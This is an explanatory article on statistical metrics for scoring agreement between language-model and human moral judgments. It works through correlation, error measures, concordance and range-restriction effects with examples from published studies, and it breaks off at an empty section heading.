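# Metrics for scoring agreement between model and human moral judgments

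## What is compared when a model's moral judgments are scored

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and if asked, they will rate how wrong a lie is or take a side in a family quarrel. Researchers give human participants and a model the same short descriptions of acts and dilemmas, then compute a score for how closely the two sets of answers agree.

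Psychologists care about that score because a model that answers as people do could replace participants in some studies. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues explored this idea in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), using GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. People also turn to chatbots for moral advice, so Russo, Röttger and colleagues asked in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) whether models reflect the range of human opinion or only the most common views.

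The scores fall into four main kinds. Item-level correlation measures how closely the model's ratings rise and fall with the average human ratings across scenarios. Researchers often also report absolute error, the distance in scale points between the model's rating and the human average. Majority-vote accuracy is the share of scenarios on which the model gives the same verdict as most participants. Distributional distance measures how far apart the spreads of human and model answers are. Per-participant prediction tests how well a particular person's answer to a particular scenario can be predicted. All four use the same kind of human data but summarize it differently, so the same model can score well on one and poorly on another.

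### People by scenarios

Human data of this kind form a table in which each row is a person and each column is a scenario, a short description of an act or dilemma (statisticians call it an item). Each cell holds that person's answer to that scenario. The ratings below are invented and use a scale from −4 (extremely wrong) to +4 (extremely good).

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
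| Person 1 | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Person 2 | −4 | −4 | 4 |
| Person 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| Person 4 | −4 | −3 | 3 |
| Person 5 | −2 | −3 | 4 |
| Person 6 | −4 | −2 | 3 |
| Person 7 | −3 | 1 | 4 |
| Person 8 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| Person 9 | −4 | 2 | 3 |
| Person 10 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Human mean** | **−3.5** | **−1.1** | **3.2** |

Real tables are larger. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues had 374 Americans rate short descriptions of behaviour, such as copying a classmate's answers in an exam, on a scale with these same endpoints. Other researchers collect a choice between two verdicts. Russo and colleagues took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They sorted the replies into "acceptable" and "unacceptable", which gave them 51,776 judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma.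 A choice is easier to collect and count than a rating, but it doesn't record severity. As Dillion and colleagues pointed out in 2023, most people would call both murder and lying immoral, though murder is far worse.

Most real tables also have gaps. Schröder and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to either the original scenarios or a reworded set, so half of every row is empty. In forum data, nearly all of the cells are blank because commenters reply to whichever posts they like. Gaps do little harm to a column average if enough people answered. They matter much more for studying individuals, which requires many answers from the same person. Some studies don't keep a separate row for each person. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, surveyed 132 people on 20 dilemmas and then merged their answers into a single "survey respondent" to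 compare with each model.

### Ten people, one scenario

Each way of condensing a column loses some information, as Scenario B shows. Its ten ratings are −4, −4, −3, −3, −3, −2, 1, 2, 2 and 3.

The human mean, the average rating that participants gave to the scenario, is −1.1. The majority label, the verdict that most participants gave, is "wrong" if every rating below zero counts as "wrong", since 60% of participants gave such a rating. The consensus level, the share of participants who gave the majority label, is therefore 0.6, not far above the 0.5 of an even split. The response distribution is the share of participants who gave each rating: 20% at −4, 30% at −3, 10% at −2, none at −1 or 0, 10% at 1, 20% at 2 and 10% at 3. The ratings form two clusters, and the human mean falls in the gap between them.

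Suppose one model answers −1 and another answers −3. The first does better only when compared with the human mean, where its absolute error is 0.1 and the second's is 1.9. Both get the majority label right, as any negative number would. The answer −1 represents the distribution very poorly because no person gave it, whereas −3 is the most common human answer. As a prediction of individuals, −1 matches no one and misses by 2.5 points on average, while −3 matches three people exactly and misses by 2.3 points on average.

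Readers also can't recover the individual answers from the mean. Nine people who say −1 and one who says −2 also average −1.1, and they all agree that the act is wrong. Averages near the middle of a scale are similarly ambiguous in real data. *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings* (2023) examined nouns that people had rated from 1 to 5 for concreteness. Among words with an average near 3, one group had 26% of raters at each extreme and only 19% in the middle, while in another group the middle was the most common answer, at 32%. Little is at stake in rating words, but the arithmetic is the same for moral ratings.

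Some of the moral scenarios in Schröder and colleagues' data have ratings about as spread out as those in the invented column. People who read about someone campaigning to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners gave an average rating of −1.35, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 2.93, compared with about 2.8 for the ten ratings of scenario B. A standard deviation that high on a nine-point scale means people disagreed widely, but they could have split into two camps or scattered across the whole range.

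The majority label has a different drawback, which is that it leaves out the judgments of four of the ten people. These may be the same people from one item to the next. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) checked how well majority labels represented the individuals who had labelled several collections of text for emotion and similar qualities. In one collection, about a third of the labellers, more than 450 people, had very low agreement with the majority label.

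### Getting a judgment out of a model

Researchers must also decide what counts as the model's answer, and they have several ways to get one.

The simplest way to get a model's judgment is to prompt it once with the scenario and the rating scale, and record the number it gives. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* for 144 scenarios with GPT-5 and three other models, and compared the ratings with the average ratings of 727 Americans. A single rating per scenario can be compared with a human mean or majority label, but it has no spread, so it can't be used to measure disagreement.

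Asking the same question many times produces a spread of answers, because a chatbot normally picks each word partly at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In their 2026 study, Dillion and colleagues also put each scenario to each model 500 times at temperature 1 and treated the replies as a simulated population. Russo and colleagues asked once per human judgment, so that they had equal numbers of human and model answers. Repeating a question with varied wording can also average out the effects of phrasing. Sauter and Schirmer posed each dilemma in three forms of question, with the two options in both orders, ten times each. They used the 60 replies to estimate the probability that the model would choose the option that breaks a moral rule.

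Chance variation in one model's replies often does not resemble the differences between people. When Schröder and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, ten times about the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners, its ratings had a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 2.93 for the human participants.

Some developers let researchers read the probabilities directly, which makes repetition unnecessary. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) used a scale from 1 to 6 and took the probability of each digit at the point where the model was about to answer. With p₁ to p₆ for those probabilities, the model's rating R is their weighted average:

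R = (1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + … + 6·p₆) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₆)

If a model gives "2" a probability of 0.5, "3" a probability of 0.3 and "5" a probability of 0.1, then R is 2.4 divided by 0.9, or about 2.7. The remaining 0.1 belongs to replies that are not ratings, so the denominator, 0.9, is the probability that the model answers with a rating. The drawback of this method is that it requires access to the model's probabilities. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) uses probabilities from seven of its eight models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not expose them, so the paper uses 20 repeated samples for that model instead.

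A persona prompt tells the model whom to imitate, and researchers use it for two different purposes. Russo and colleagues drew an age and a gender at random for each query, hoping that varied personas would produce a more human spread of verdicts. Their personas don't correspond to participants, so individual answers can't be checked against a real person's. Dillion and colleagues instead used real respondents to an international survey on family values, 500 from each of 32 countries. They gave Llama 3.3 70B each respondent's age, sex, country, education, employment, religion and type of home area, and compared its reply with that respondent's answer. A person's earlier decisions can replace the description. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) showed models 20 choices that one person had made about which patient should receive a kidney, and had them predict that person's next 20.

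Researchers can also ask the model to estimate how people would respond. Dillion and colleagues had models state what share of participants would pick each of the nine points from −4 to +4. In another version, the models estimated only the mean and standard deviation, and the researchers used those two numbers to draw a bell-shaped curve cut off at the ends of the scale. For scenario B, even perfect estimates of both would produce a curve that peaks near −1, where nobody answered. A longer version of the prompt therefore let the model report two peaks.

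| How researchers obtain the judgment | What they get for one scenario | Scores it suits |
|---|---|---|
| One rating | A single number | Item-level correlation, absolute error, majority-vote accuracy |
| Repeated samples | A spread of answers and their average | The same, and distributional distance |
| Answer probabilities | A probability for every option | The same, and distributional distance |
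| Persona prompt | One answer per described person | All four if the personas describe the actual participants; otherwise all but per-participant prediction |
| Estimate of human responses | A predicted mean, or a share for every option | All but per-participant prediction |

These methods can give quite different distributions for the same model, so a distributional distance always depends on both the model and how it was asked.

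A model's estimate of other people's answers is also distinct from its own verdict, and a score can mix the two up. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime, and varied how well the witness knows the culprit. It posed three questions: is it right to report the crime, do people report it, and do you report it? For every model, the median share of "yes" answers to the first question was above 0.9. "Yes" was much less common when the question was what people do, especially when the culprit was a friend or relative. The models' answers about themselves stayed close to their answers about what is right. The study shows that a small change in the question can change the answer a great deal, but it asked about people's conduct, so it leaves open whether models would also expect people's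 moral *opinions* to differ from their own.

### Three levels of match

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) sorts comparisons between models and people into three levels. The paper is about surrogates, which are model answers that researchers use in place of human ones, but the levels apply to any table of people's answers to scenarios. At the level of item means, the model's average answer to each scenario must match the human mean. At the level of distributions, the model's answers must also have the same spread and shape as the human ones. At the level of individuals, each prediction must match the answer of the person it is meant for. The majority label belongs with item means, the lowest level, because it also reduces the answers to each scenario to one value.

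They argue for keeping the top two levels apart with a thought experiment. A model reproduces the ten ratings of scenario B exactly, each for the right person, and its predictions are then randomly reassigned among the ten people. The mean is still −1.1 and the distribution still matches perfectly, but the predictions now differ from people's actual ratings by about 2.9 points on average, worse than the 2.5 points of a model that answers −1 for everybody. A perfect distribution is therefore not evidence that a model can tell one person from another.

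Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on surrogates from 2023 onwards to see which levels researchers test. Of these, 52 were empirical papers that supported the use of surrogates, and the reviewers classified each by the strongest check it reported. Thirty-five tested only item means or other group-level figures, 11 went as far as distributions, and 6 went as far as individuals. The 35 include Dillion and colleagues' 2023 study of GPT-3.5.

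The count covers social science in general, including marketing, economics, political science and healthcare, so it gives no separate figure for moral judgment. Ahn and colleagues say their pool is not a representative sample of the field. They left 16 critical papers out of the classification, and critics have more reason to run the harder tests. They did not count a histogram without a statistic as a test of distributions, and they placed a paper at the individual level only if it scored several answers from each participant against predictions made for that participant, so looser rules would move some papers up. Even the six papers at the top did not compare their models with an item-mean baseline, which predicts the average human answer to each item for every person.

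## Correlation across scenarios and what it leaves out

The best-known claim that a language model judges as people do rests on an item-level correlation between the model's ratings and the mean human ratings. Like any score based on means, this correlation ignores disagreement among participants. It also ignores how far apart the model's rating and the human mean are on the scale, which is the omission researchers have argued about most.

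### Pearson's r and Spearman's rank correlation

Suppose a researcher plots every scenario as a point, with its human mean on the horizontal axis and the model's rating on the vertical axis. Pearson's r, the usual form of the metric, measures how closely the points follow a straight line. If hᵢ is the human mean for scenario i, mᵢ is the model's rating, and h̄ and m̄ are the averages of each over all scenarios, then

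r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

For each scenario, the numerator multiplies the human mean's deviation from the average human mean by the model rating's deviation from the model's average. The product is positive when both lie on the same side of their averages and negative when they lie on opposite sides. The denominator keeps r between −1 and 1. An r of 1 means all the points lie on one rising line, and an r of 0 means no straight line helps predict one set of ratings from the other.

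Spearman's rank correlation is the same calculation on ranks. The researcher numbers the scenarios from the lowest human mean to the highest, does the same with the model's ratings, and correlates the two sets of numbers. If there are no ties among n scenarios, and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of scenario i, the formula shrinks to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

Spearman's coefficient reaches 1 whenever the model puts the scenarios in the same order as people do, even if the points follow a curve.

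### How a model can score 1.0 and be wrong every time

Adding two points to every model rating also adds two points to the model's average, so each distance mᵢ − m̄ stays the same, and so does r. Halving every model rating halves both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so r again stays the same. Neither change affects the order of the scenarios, so Spearman's coefficient doesn't change either.

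Here are four imaginary models that rate scenarios A, B and C from the invented table of ten participants:

| | A | B | C | Pearson's r | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human mean** | −3.5 | −1.1 | 3.2 | | |
| Every human mean lowered by 0.5 | −4.0 | −1.6 | 2.7 | 1.000 | 0.5 |
| Every human mean halved | −1.75 | −0.55 | 1.6 | 1.000 | 1.3 |
| Every human mean halved, then raised by 2 | 0.25 | 1.45 | 3.6 | 1.000 | 2.2 |
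| Small errors in both directions | −3.3 | −1.4 | 3.4 | 0.997 | 0.2 |

The model with the halved and raised ratings correlates perfectly with the human ratings, yet it rates no scenario as wrong. It even gives a slightly positive rating to scenario A, which people rated near the bottom of the scale. The model with small errors is never off by more than 0.3 points, but it is the only one of the four with an r below 1.

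Medical statisticians encountered this problem decades ago when comparing instruments that measure the same thing. Analyse-it's software documentation page *Correlation coefficient*, which draws on a 1986 paper by Martin Bland and Douglas Altman, gives the example of a method that always reports double the value of another, so that the two correlate highly but agree poorly.

Correlation is a fair test when a researcher needs only the order of the scenarios, for example to choose which of 50 drafts people will find worst. It is not enough when the researcher wants to replace human mean ratings with the model's, because then the values themselves have to be right.

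### The correlation of 0.95

The metric became famous through a 2023 result from Dillion and colleagues. They took 464 scenarios from five published papers, with acts that ranged from stealing a parking space to saving someone from an oncoming car. GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) rated each one, and its ratings correlated with the human means at r = 0.95. For one of the five sets, the researchers could also compare the model with subgroups of participants, and r stayed above 0.93 for each gender and age group.

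Before the test, the researchers showed the model 16 other scenarios from one of the same papers. Rated examples can teach a model how people use a scale, so these may have brought its ratings closer to the human means.

For comparison, they cited an r of 0.79 from a 2022 paper by Schramowski and colleagues, in which an older model predicted whether people would call an act immoral. The two correlations come from different scenarios and kinds of rating, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of progress.

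Dillion and colleagues were more cautious about the 0.95 correlation than many who later quoted it. They called it "just one anecdote" and suggested that moral judgment might be an unusually easy case, because so much of it depends on features that are plain in the text, such as intent, harm and a vulnerable victim. They also found that people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team but GPT-3.5 did not, and that GPT-3.5 judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Both cases set one moral consideration against another, such as loyalty against good sportsmanship. A few such disagreements barely lower a correlation over 464 scenarios, most of which describe acts that are obviously kind, obviously cruel or morally neutral.

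### High correlation, wrong ratings

Matthew Grizzard, whose earlier work supplied one of the five sets of scenarios, led a study in *Scientific Reports* that challenged this result. His team compared average ratings from 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with the predictions of GPT-4o and text-davinci-003, the model that had produced the 0.95 correlation. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the predictions again correlated highly with the human means but differed from them clearly and meaningfully on 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

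The models also used few points on the scale. One gave only nine different ratings to the 60 situations and the other gave 16, while the human means took 57 different values. The 2023 data show the same clumping. GPT-3.5 gave 2.45 both to helping a neighbour move a piano, which people rated 2.35, and to winning a weightlifting contest at the gym, which people rated 0.41.

Clumping hardly lowers a correlation. Suppose the human means are spread evenly along the scale, and a model sorts the scenarios perfectly into k equally wide grades and gives every scenario in a grade the same rating. Then

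r = √(1 − 1/k²)

If human mean ratings were spread evenly across the scale, a model that sorted acts correctly into nine equal grades would correlate with them at r = 0.99. With three grades, which amounts to calling each act bad, neutral or good, r would still be 0.94, about as high as GPT-3.5's well-known result. Real human means are not spread evenly, so the exact figures would differ, but a model can clearly get a very high r even if it rates murder and shoplifting the same.

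However, the count of distinct values is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. An average over hundreds of people can fall almost anywhere between two scale points, so nearly every scenario will get its own value, while one person who answers in whole numbers from −4 to 4 can use at most nine values. The clumping therefore shows that a single rating from one of these models is a poor substitute for a human *mean*, but not that the models make fewer distinctions than a typical participant. The figure of 52 out of 60 also depends on how large a gap counts as meaningful, since with this many participants even a small difference can be statistically reliable. The exaggeration at both ends is more serious because it is consistent and r cannot detect it.

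### Measures that catch the errors

GPT-4o-mini shows the same exaggeration in the data of Schröder and colleagues, who took 30 scenarios from the 2023 set and gave them to new participants. These are the first nine in alphabetical order, in their original meaning:

| What Person X did | Human mean | GPT-4o-mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays off debts before buying things | 2.56 | 3.70 | 1.14 |
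| Kept his wife from leaving home or seeing others | −3.00 | −3.98 | −0.98 |
| Broke a wounded combatant's hand to get information | −2.30 | −3.94 | −1.64 |
| Took in five nieces and nephews while a sister was ill | 3.40 | 3.89 | 0.49 |
| Closed the elevator before an elderly neighbour got in | −2.36 | −3.47 | −1.11 |
| Copied a classmate's answers in an exam | −2.24 | −3.80 | −1.56 |
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 | −0.96 |
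| Turned down a well-paid job at a weapons company | 2.40 | 3.86 | 1.46 |
| Drove an hour out of the way to give a friend a lift | 3.14 | 3.78 | 0.64 |

The model's rating is more extreme than the human mean every time, partly because a few mild or contrary answers pull the human mean away from the end of the scale. If a model gives nearly the same rating on each attempt, its average isn't pulled inward in this way. In scenario A of the invented data, the most common human answer was −4 but the mean was −3.5. GPT-4o-mini may therefore be closer to the most common human answer than to the human mean on some of these scenarios.

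Pearson's r for the nine scenarios is 0.99. The other measures below come from the same 18 numbers. Here s_h is the standard deviation of the human means across scenarios, and s_m is the standard deviation of the model's ratings.

| Measure | How to compute it | Perfect value | GPT-4o-mini, nine scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | Formula above | 1 | 0.99 |
| Spearman's ρ | Formula above | 1 | 0.87 |
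| Mean signed error | Average of mᵢ − hᵢ | 0 | −0.28 |
| Mean absolute error | Average of mᵢ − hᵢ without its sign | 0 | 1.11 |
| Mean squared error | Average of (mᵢ − hᵢ)² | 0 | 1.37 |
| Regression slope | r · s_m / s_h | 1 | 1.38 |
| Regression intercept | m̄ − slope · h̄ | 0 | −0.22 |
| Concordance coefficient | 2·r·s_h·s_m / [s_h² + s_m² + (h̄ − m̄)²] | 1 | 0.94 |

Spearman's coefficient is lower than Pearson's here because the model often gets the order wrong among the bad acts and among the good ones. Those mistakes have little effect on Pearson's r because the gap between the two groups is much larger than the differences within them.

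**Signed, absolute and squared error.** The mean signed error shows whether a model rates too high or too low overall. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which compares the scores that models and people give to written answers, calls it signed bias and reports it with Pearson's r, Spearman's coefficient and the mean absolute error. On its own, the mean signed error can hide large errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. GPT-4o-mini rates the four good acts 0.93 points too high on average and the five bad acts 1.25 points too low, but its mean signed error is only −0.28. The mean absolute error ignores the direction of each error and is 1.11 points. Mean squared error also ignores direction, but it penalizes large errors more heavily, so one error of two points counts as much as four errors of one point. Its square root, here 1.17, is in scale points.

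The **slope and intercept** describe the straight line that best predicts the model's rating from the human mean. A slope of 1.38 means that when people rate one act a point better than another, the model tends to rate it 1.38 points better. The slope is therefore the most direct measure of exaggeration. A slope below 1 would mean that the model's ratings are compressed toward the middle of the scale. The intercept is the rating that the line predicts for an act that people consider neutral.

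Mean squared error also divides exactly into three parts, which shows how little of it a correlation can register:

MSE = (m̄ − h̄)² + (s_m − s_h)² + 2·s_h·s_m·(1 − r)

The first part of the error comes from a shift of all the ratings, the second from stretching or squeezing them, and the third from scatter around the line. Only the third contains r. For GPT-4o-mini's nine ratings, the parts are 0.08, 1.13 and 0.16, so stretching accounts for more than four-fifths of the error and scatter for about an eighth.

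In 1989 the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed the concordance correlation coefficient, which, unlike r, falls when one set of ratings is shifted or rescaled relative to the other. Like r, it ranges from −1 to 1. Penn State's *Concordance Correlation Coefficient for Measuring Agreement* gives the formula. For the imaginary model that halved the human means and then added two points, the coefficient is 0.53, while r is 1.

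The drawback is that it can still look flattering. *Using multiple agreement methods for continuous repeated measures data*, a tutorial for medical researchers, warns that the range of the data strongly affects the coefficient, that it is hard to decide how high is high enough, and that the result isn't in the original units. GPT-4o-mini's ratings show why the range matters. They are off by more than a point on average, and the coefficient is still 0.94. Rearranging the formula gives the reason:

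concordance = 1 − MSE / [s_h² + s_m² + (h̄ − m̄)²]

The more widely the scenarios range from terrible to admirable, the larger the denominator becomes and the less any given error counts.

**The Bland–Altman plot.** Bland and Altman proposed looking at the differences directly. For each scenario, the researcher plots the difference between the model's rating and the human mean against the average of the two. A horizontal line marks the mean difference, and two more, 1.96 standard deviations above and below it, mark the limits within which about 95% of differences should fall if they follow a bell curve. For the nine scenarios, the mean difference is −0.28 and the limits are about −2.6 and 2.1.

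In this case the shape of the plot is more informative than the limits. The bad acts are at the lower left, where the model's ratings are too harsh, and the good acts are at the upper right, where its ratings are too generous. The limits assume that the differences have the same average and spread all along the scale, which isn't true when the plot slopes like this. Reporting only the limits would wrongly suggest that the model is as likely to rate a cruel act too generously as too harshly.

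### Newer models on 144 scenarios

The 2026 paper by Dillion and colleagues addresses Grizzard's criticism and reports mean squared error alongside r. Over its 144 scenarios, r ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. Mean squared error was 1.92 for GPT-3.5, 1.37 for GPT-4o-mini, 1.00 for GPT-5 and 0.57 for Qwen-3-32B. The square roots, which express the error in scale points, are about 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8.

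The contrast between the two metrics is sharpest on the 72 scenarios that came from the 2023 set (correlations were a little lower on the 72 that the researchers had rewritten):

| Model | Pearson's r | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.97 | 0.53 |

The four models have nearly the same r, with GPT-5 slightly ahead. GPT-3.5's squared error, however, is about three times Qwen-3-32B's, and GPT-5 ranks second on this measure.

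Dillion and colleagues also tested for directional bias, here meaning a mean signed error reliably different from zero. GPT-3.5 rated the 72 older scenarios about 0.4 points lower than people did, while the three newer models showed no directional bias on either half of the scenarios. The researchers suggest that newer generations may capture human moral judgments better than the models Grizzard tested, and the fall in squared error from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 supports this.

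The bias test is weak evidence on Grizzard's main complaint, though, because a model that rates good acts too high and bad acts too low can still have a mean signed error of zero. GPT-4o-mini's errors nearly cancelled in this way in the nine scenarios above. A regression slope for each model would show whether it exaggerates, but the paper gives none for the moral scenarios. On the older scenarios, GPT-5 has almost no shift and its r is at least as high as Qwen's, so by the three-part formula its larger squared error must come from the spread of its ratings. Most likely GPT-5 still exaggerates, as earlier OpenAI models did, and Qwen does so less.

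Even a perfect model would show some error, because the human means are estimates. When the researchers split the participants into random halves, the means of the two halves differed by 0.23 points on average.

Dillion and colleagues asked the three OpenAI models how confident they were in each rating, on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-5's confidence had essentially no relation to its absolute error (r = −0.02). GPT-3.5 tended to be slightly more accurate when it was more confident (r = −0.21), and GPT-4o-mini slightly less accurate (r = 0.20). Researchers using these models therefore can't rely on checking only the low-confidence ratings against human data.

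Squared error can mislead too, as the same paper's second dataset shows. Two models estimated the average answer in each of 32 countries to 36 survey questions about family values. GPT-4.1's estimates had a higher correlation with the human means than Llama 3.3 70B's (0.60 against 0.50), but also a higher squared error (0.43 against 0.34). The regression slopes in the paper imply that GPT-4.1's estimates varied about 1.2 times as much as the human means, and Llama's about 0.8 times as much. When a model is often wrong about which averages are high and which are low, estimates near the middle produce less squared error than widely spread ones.

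The same figures imply that the human means had a variance of about 0.4. Anyone who knew the overall average answer and gave it for every question in every country would therefore have had a squared error of about 0.4, slightly lower than GPT-4.1's. Such extreme caution would be useless, because it wouldn't distinguish one question from another.

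## How the choice of scenarios changes a correlation

An item-level correlation depends on the scenarios as well as on the model. A model that differs from the human mean rating by about the same amount on every scenario can score 0.5 on one set of scenarios and 0.95 on another.

### A narrow range lowers the correlation

Scenarios that are mostly clear-cut cases at both ends of the scale, with few in between, raise r. A narrow range in the statistical sense, where the human means lie close together, lowers it. A narrow range of this kind therefore doesn't explain a correlation that looks too high, though it may be fair to blame scenarios that are narrow in the sense of covering few kinds of moral problem.

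Universities, for example, admit applicants with high test scores, so a study of admitted students compares people with similar scores. Among these students, the test correlates only weakly with later marks, even if it would easily separate strong applicants from weak ones. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* cites the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks the people who passed it.

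The same thing happens with moral scenarios. Suppose an imaginary model's rating always equals the human mean plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so that it misses by about 0.8 points on average. Its correlation with people then depends only on the spread of the human means, which is their standard deviation across scenarios:

| Human means in the set | Spread | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
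| Half at −3 and half at +3 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Evenly spaced from −3 to +3 | 1.7 | 0.87 |
| Evenly spaced from −1 to +1 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

A short formula converts the correlation on one set into the correlation to expect on another. If u is the spread of the new set divided by the spread of the old one, then

r′ = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Using scenarios that are four times as widely spread raises a correlation of 0.56 to about 0.94.

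The formula follows from splitting the variance of the model's ratings into a part that follows the human means and a part that is error. The ratio of the first part to the second is r²/(1 − r²). Moving the human means u times as far apart multiplies the first part by u² and leaves the error alone, so

r′²/(1 − r′²) = u² · r²/(1 − r²)

and solving for r′ gives the formula. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* lists an equivalent version under its usual name, Thorndike Case 2. Psychologists mostly use it to estimate how well a test would predict performance among all applicants when they have results only for those selected.

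Gross and Fleischman describe the formula's assumptions in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*. The relation between the two variables must be linear, with equal scatter throughout, and selection must depend on only one of them, which here would be the human mean. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* reports that corrected correlations tend to be less biased than uncorrected ones even when the assumptions fail. Equal scatter is doubtful for moral ratings because a model's ratings can't go below −4 or above +4, which leaves them less room to vary near the ends of the scale.

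### Thirty scenarios in two clusters

The 30 original scenarios in Schröder and colleagues' data illustrate how the choice of scenarios can affect a correlation, because the paper reports both the human mean and GPT-4o-mini's average rating for each one. People rated the acts in 16 scenarios as good, with means from 2.40 to 3.40, and those in the other 14 as bad, with means from −3.49 to −1.96. No scenario has a human mean between −1.96 and 2.40, a gap that covers more than half the scale.

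| | Scenarios | Spread of human means | Pearson's r | Concordance | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 2.94 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Good acts | 16 | 0.31 | −0.09 | −0.03 | 0.70 |
| Bad acts | 14 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 1.11 |

The correlations for the two groups were calculated from the published ratings; Schröder and colleagues did not report them. They cover one model from 2024 and are imprecise because there are so few scenarios. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.42 for the good acts and from about 0.05 to 0.84 for the bad ones.

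Across all 30 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini's ratings appear to match people's almost perfectly, but among the good acts alone, they have essentially no relation to the human means. For example, people rated someone who looked for the owner of an expensive briefcase higher (3.36) than someone who turned down a well-paid job at a weapons company (2.40), while GPT-4o-mini rated the person who turned down the job slightly higher (3.86 against 3.64).

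The model does better on the bad acts, but much of the 0.56 correlation comes from two mild ones, lashing a pony and closing an elevator on an elderly neighbour. Without them, r drops to about 0.27. The model's ratings of the 14 bad acts all fall between −4.00 and −3.47, a range a third as wide as that of the human means. People rated shaking a baby until it suffered brain damage 1.5 points worse than lashing the pony, and GPT-4o-mini rated it 0.4 points worse.

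GPT-4o-mini's ten ratings of one good act, giving a coat to someone who was cold, averaged 3.04 with a standard deviation of 2.47, far larger than for any other original scenario. Nine answers of about 3.8 and a single −4 would produce these figures, so the model probably gave one stray reply. Dropping the scenario moves the correlation among the good acts only from −0.09 to −0.06.

The overall r is so high because about 98% of the variance in the human means comes from the difference between the good acts and the bad acts. A predictor that answers +1 for every good act and −1 for every bad one correlates with the human means at 0.992, compared with 0.991 for GPT-4o-mini. Randomly shuffling the model's ratings within each group would still leave r at 0.99 on average.

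A little algebra shows how general this is. Suppose half the scenarios cluster around +d and half around −d, in both the human and the model ratings. Within each cluster, both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of w and no relation to each other. Then

r = d² / (d² + w²)

If model and human ratings both cluster around +3 and −3, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each cluster, r is 0.97. This correlation comes entirely from agreement about which acts are good and which are bad.

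The distance between the good and bad acts also inflates the concordance coefficient, which is 0.96 for the whole set but close to zero within each group. The mean absolute error varies much less, from 0.70 for the good acts to 1.11 for the bad ones, and is 0.89 overall.

The correlations within the groups can also mislead, so they do not justify dismissing the 0.99. The human means within each group lie close together, which lowers r even for a fairly accurate model, and any noise in those means lowers it further. For the 14 bad acts, the range formula converts 0.56 to 0.98 at the spread of the full set, so for these acts a correlation of 0.56 and one near 0.99 can reflect the same accuracy. The formula fails for the good acts, where it converts −0.09 to about −0.7. It extends the faint downward trend among the good acts in a straight line across the whole scale, but the bad acts lie far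 from that line.

The correlation for the whole set is the relevant one for sorting descriptions into kind and cruel. But psychologists more often want to know things like whether an apology makes a theft seem less bad, and then all of their scenarios are on the same side of the scale. The correlation of 0.99 gives them little reason to trust the model's answer.

### Why test sets have two clusters

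The clusters come from the way psychologists write scenarios. One source of the 464 scenarios behind GPT-3.5's correlation of 0.95 was *Impression formation stimuli* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2022), a collection of statements meant to give readers a clear impression of a person. The researchers decided in advance to include 48 statements about morally good behaviour, 48 about morally bad behaviour, 40 about competence or incompetence, and 24 neutral ones. They wrote some statements, adapted others from earlier studies, and had 100 people rate each one. This is a sensible design for studying impressions, because researchers need acts that nearly everyone will read the same way.

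Unlike Schröder and colleagues' 30 scenarios, this collection includes statements with ratings near the middle, but most of them describe acts that have little to do with morality. This is because the 40 statements about competence were also meant to be morally neutral. For example, Person X sneezes loudly in an important meeting (−0.11) or has never learned to ride a bicycle (−0.01). More than two dozen statements have means between −0.5 and 0.2, and 39 have means below −2. Only 11 fall between −2 and −0.5, the range for acts that people consider wrong but not terrible, such as cheating friends at cards or skipping a coworker's funeral after a disagreement.

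Neutral acts are also easy for a model to rate. Nearly everyone agreed that the sneeze was neither good nor bad, and its ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.51. Ratings of someone who burned their country's flag had a standard deviation of 1.70 around a mean of −1.37. A model can rate the sneeze correctly by classifying it as not a moral matter, but rating the flag burning requires weighing considerations on which people differ. Adding more acts like the sneeze to a test set would fill the gap in a plot of the human means without making the test much harder.

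### Rewording the scenarios

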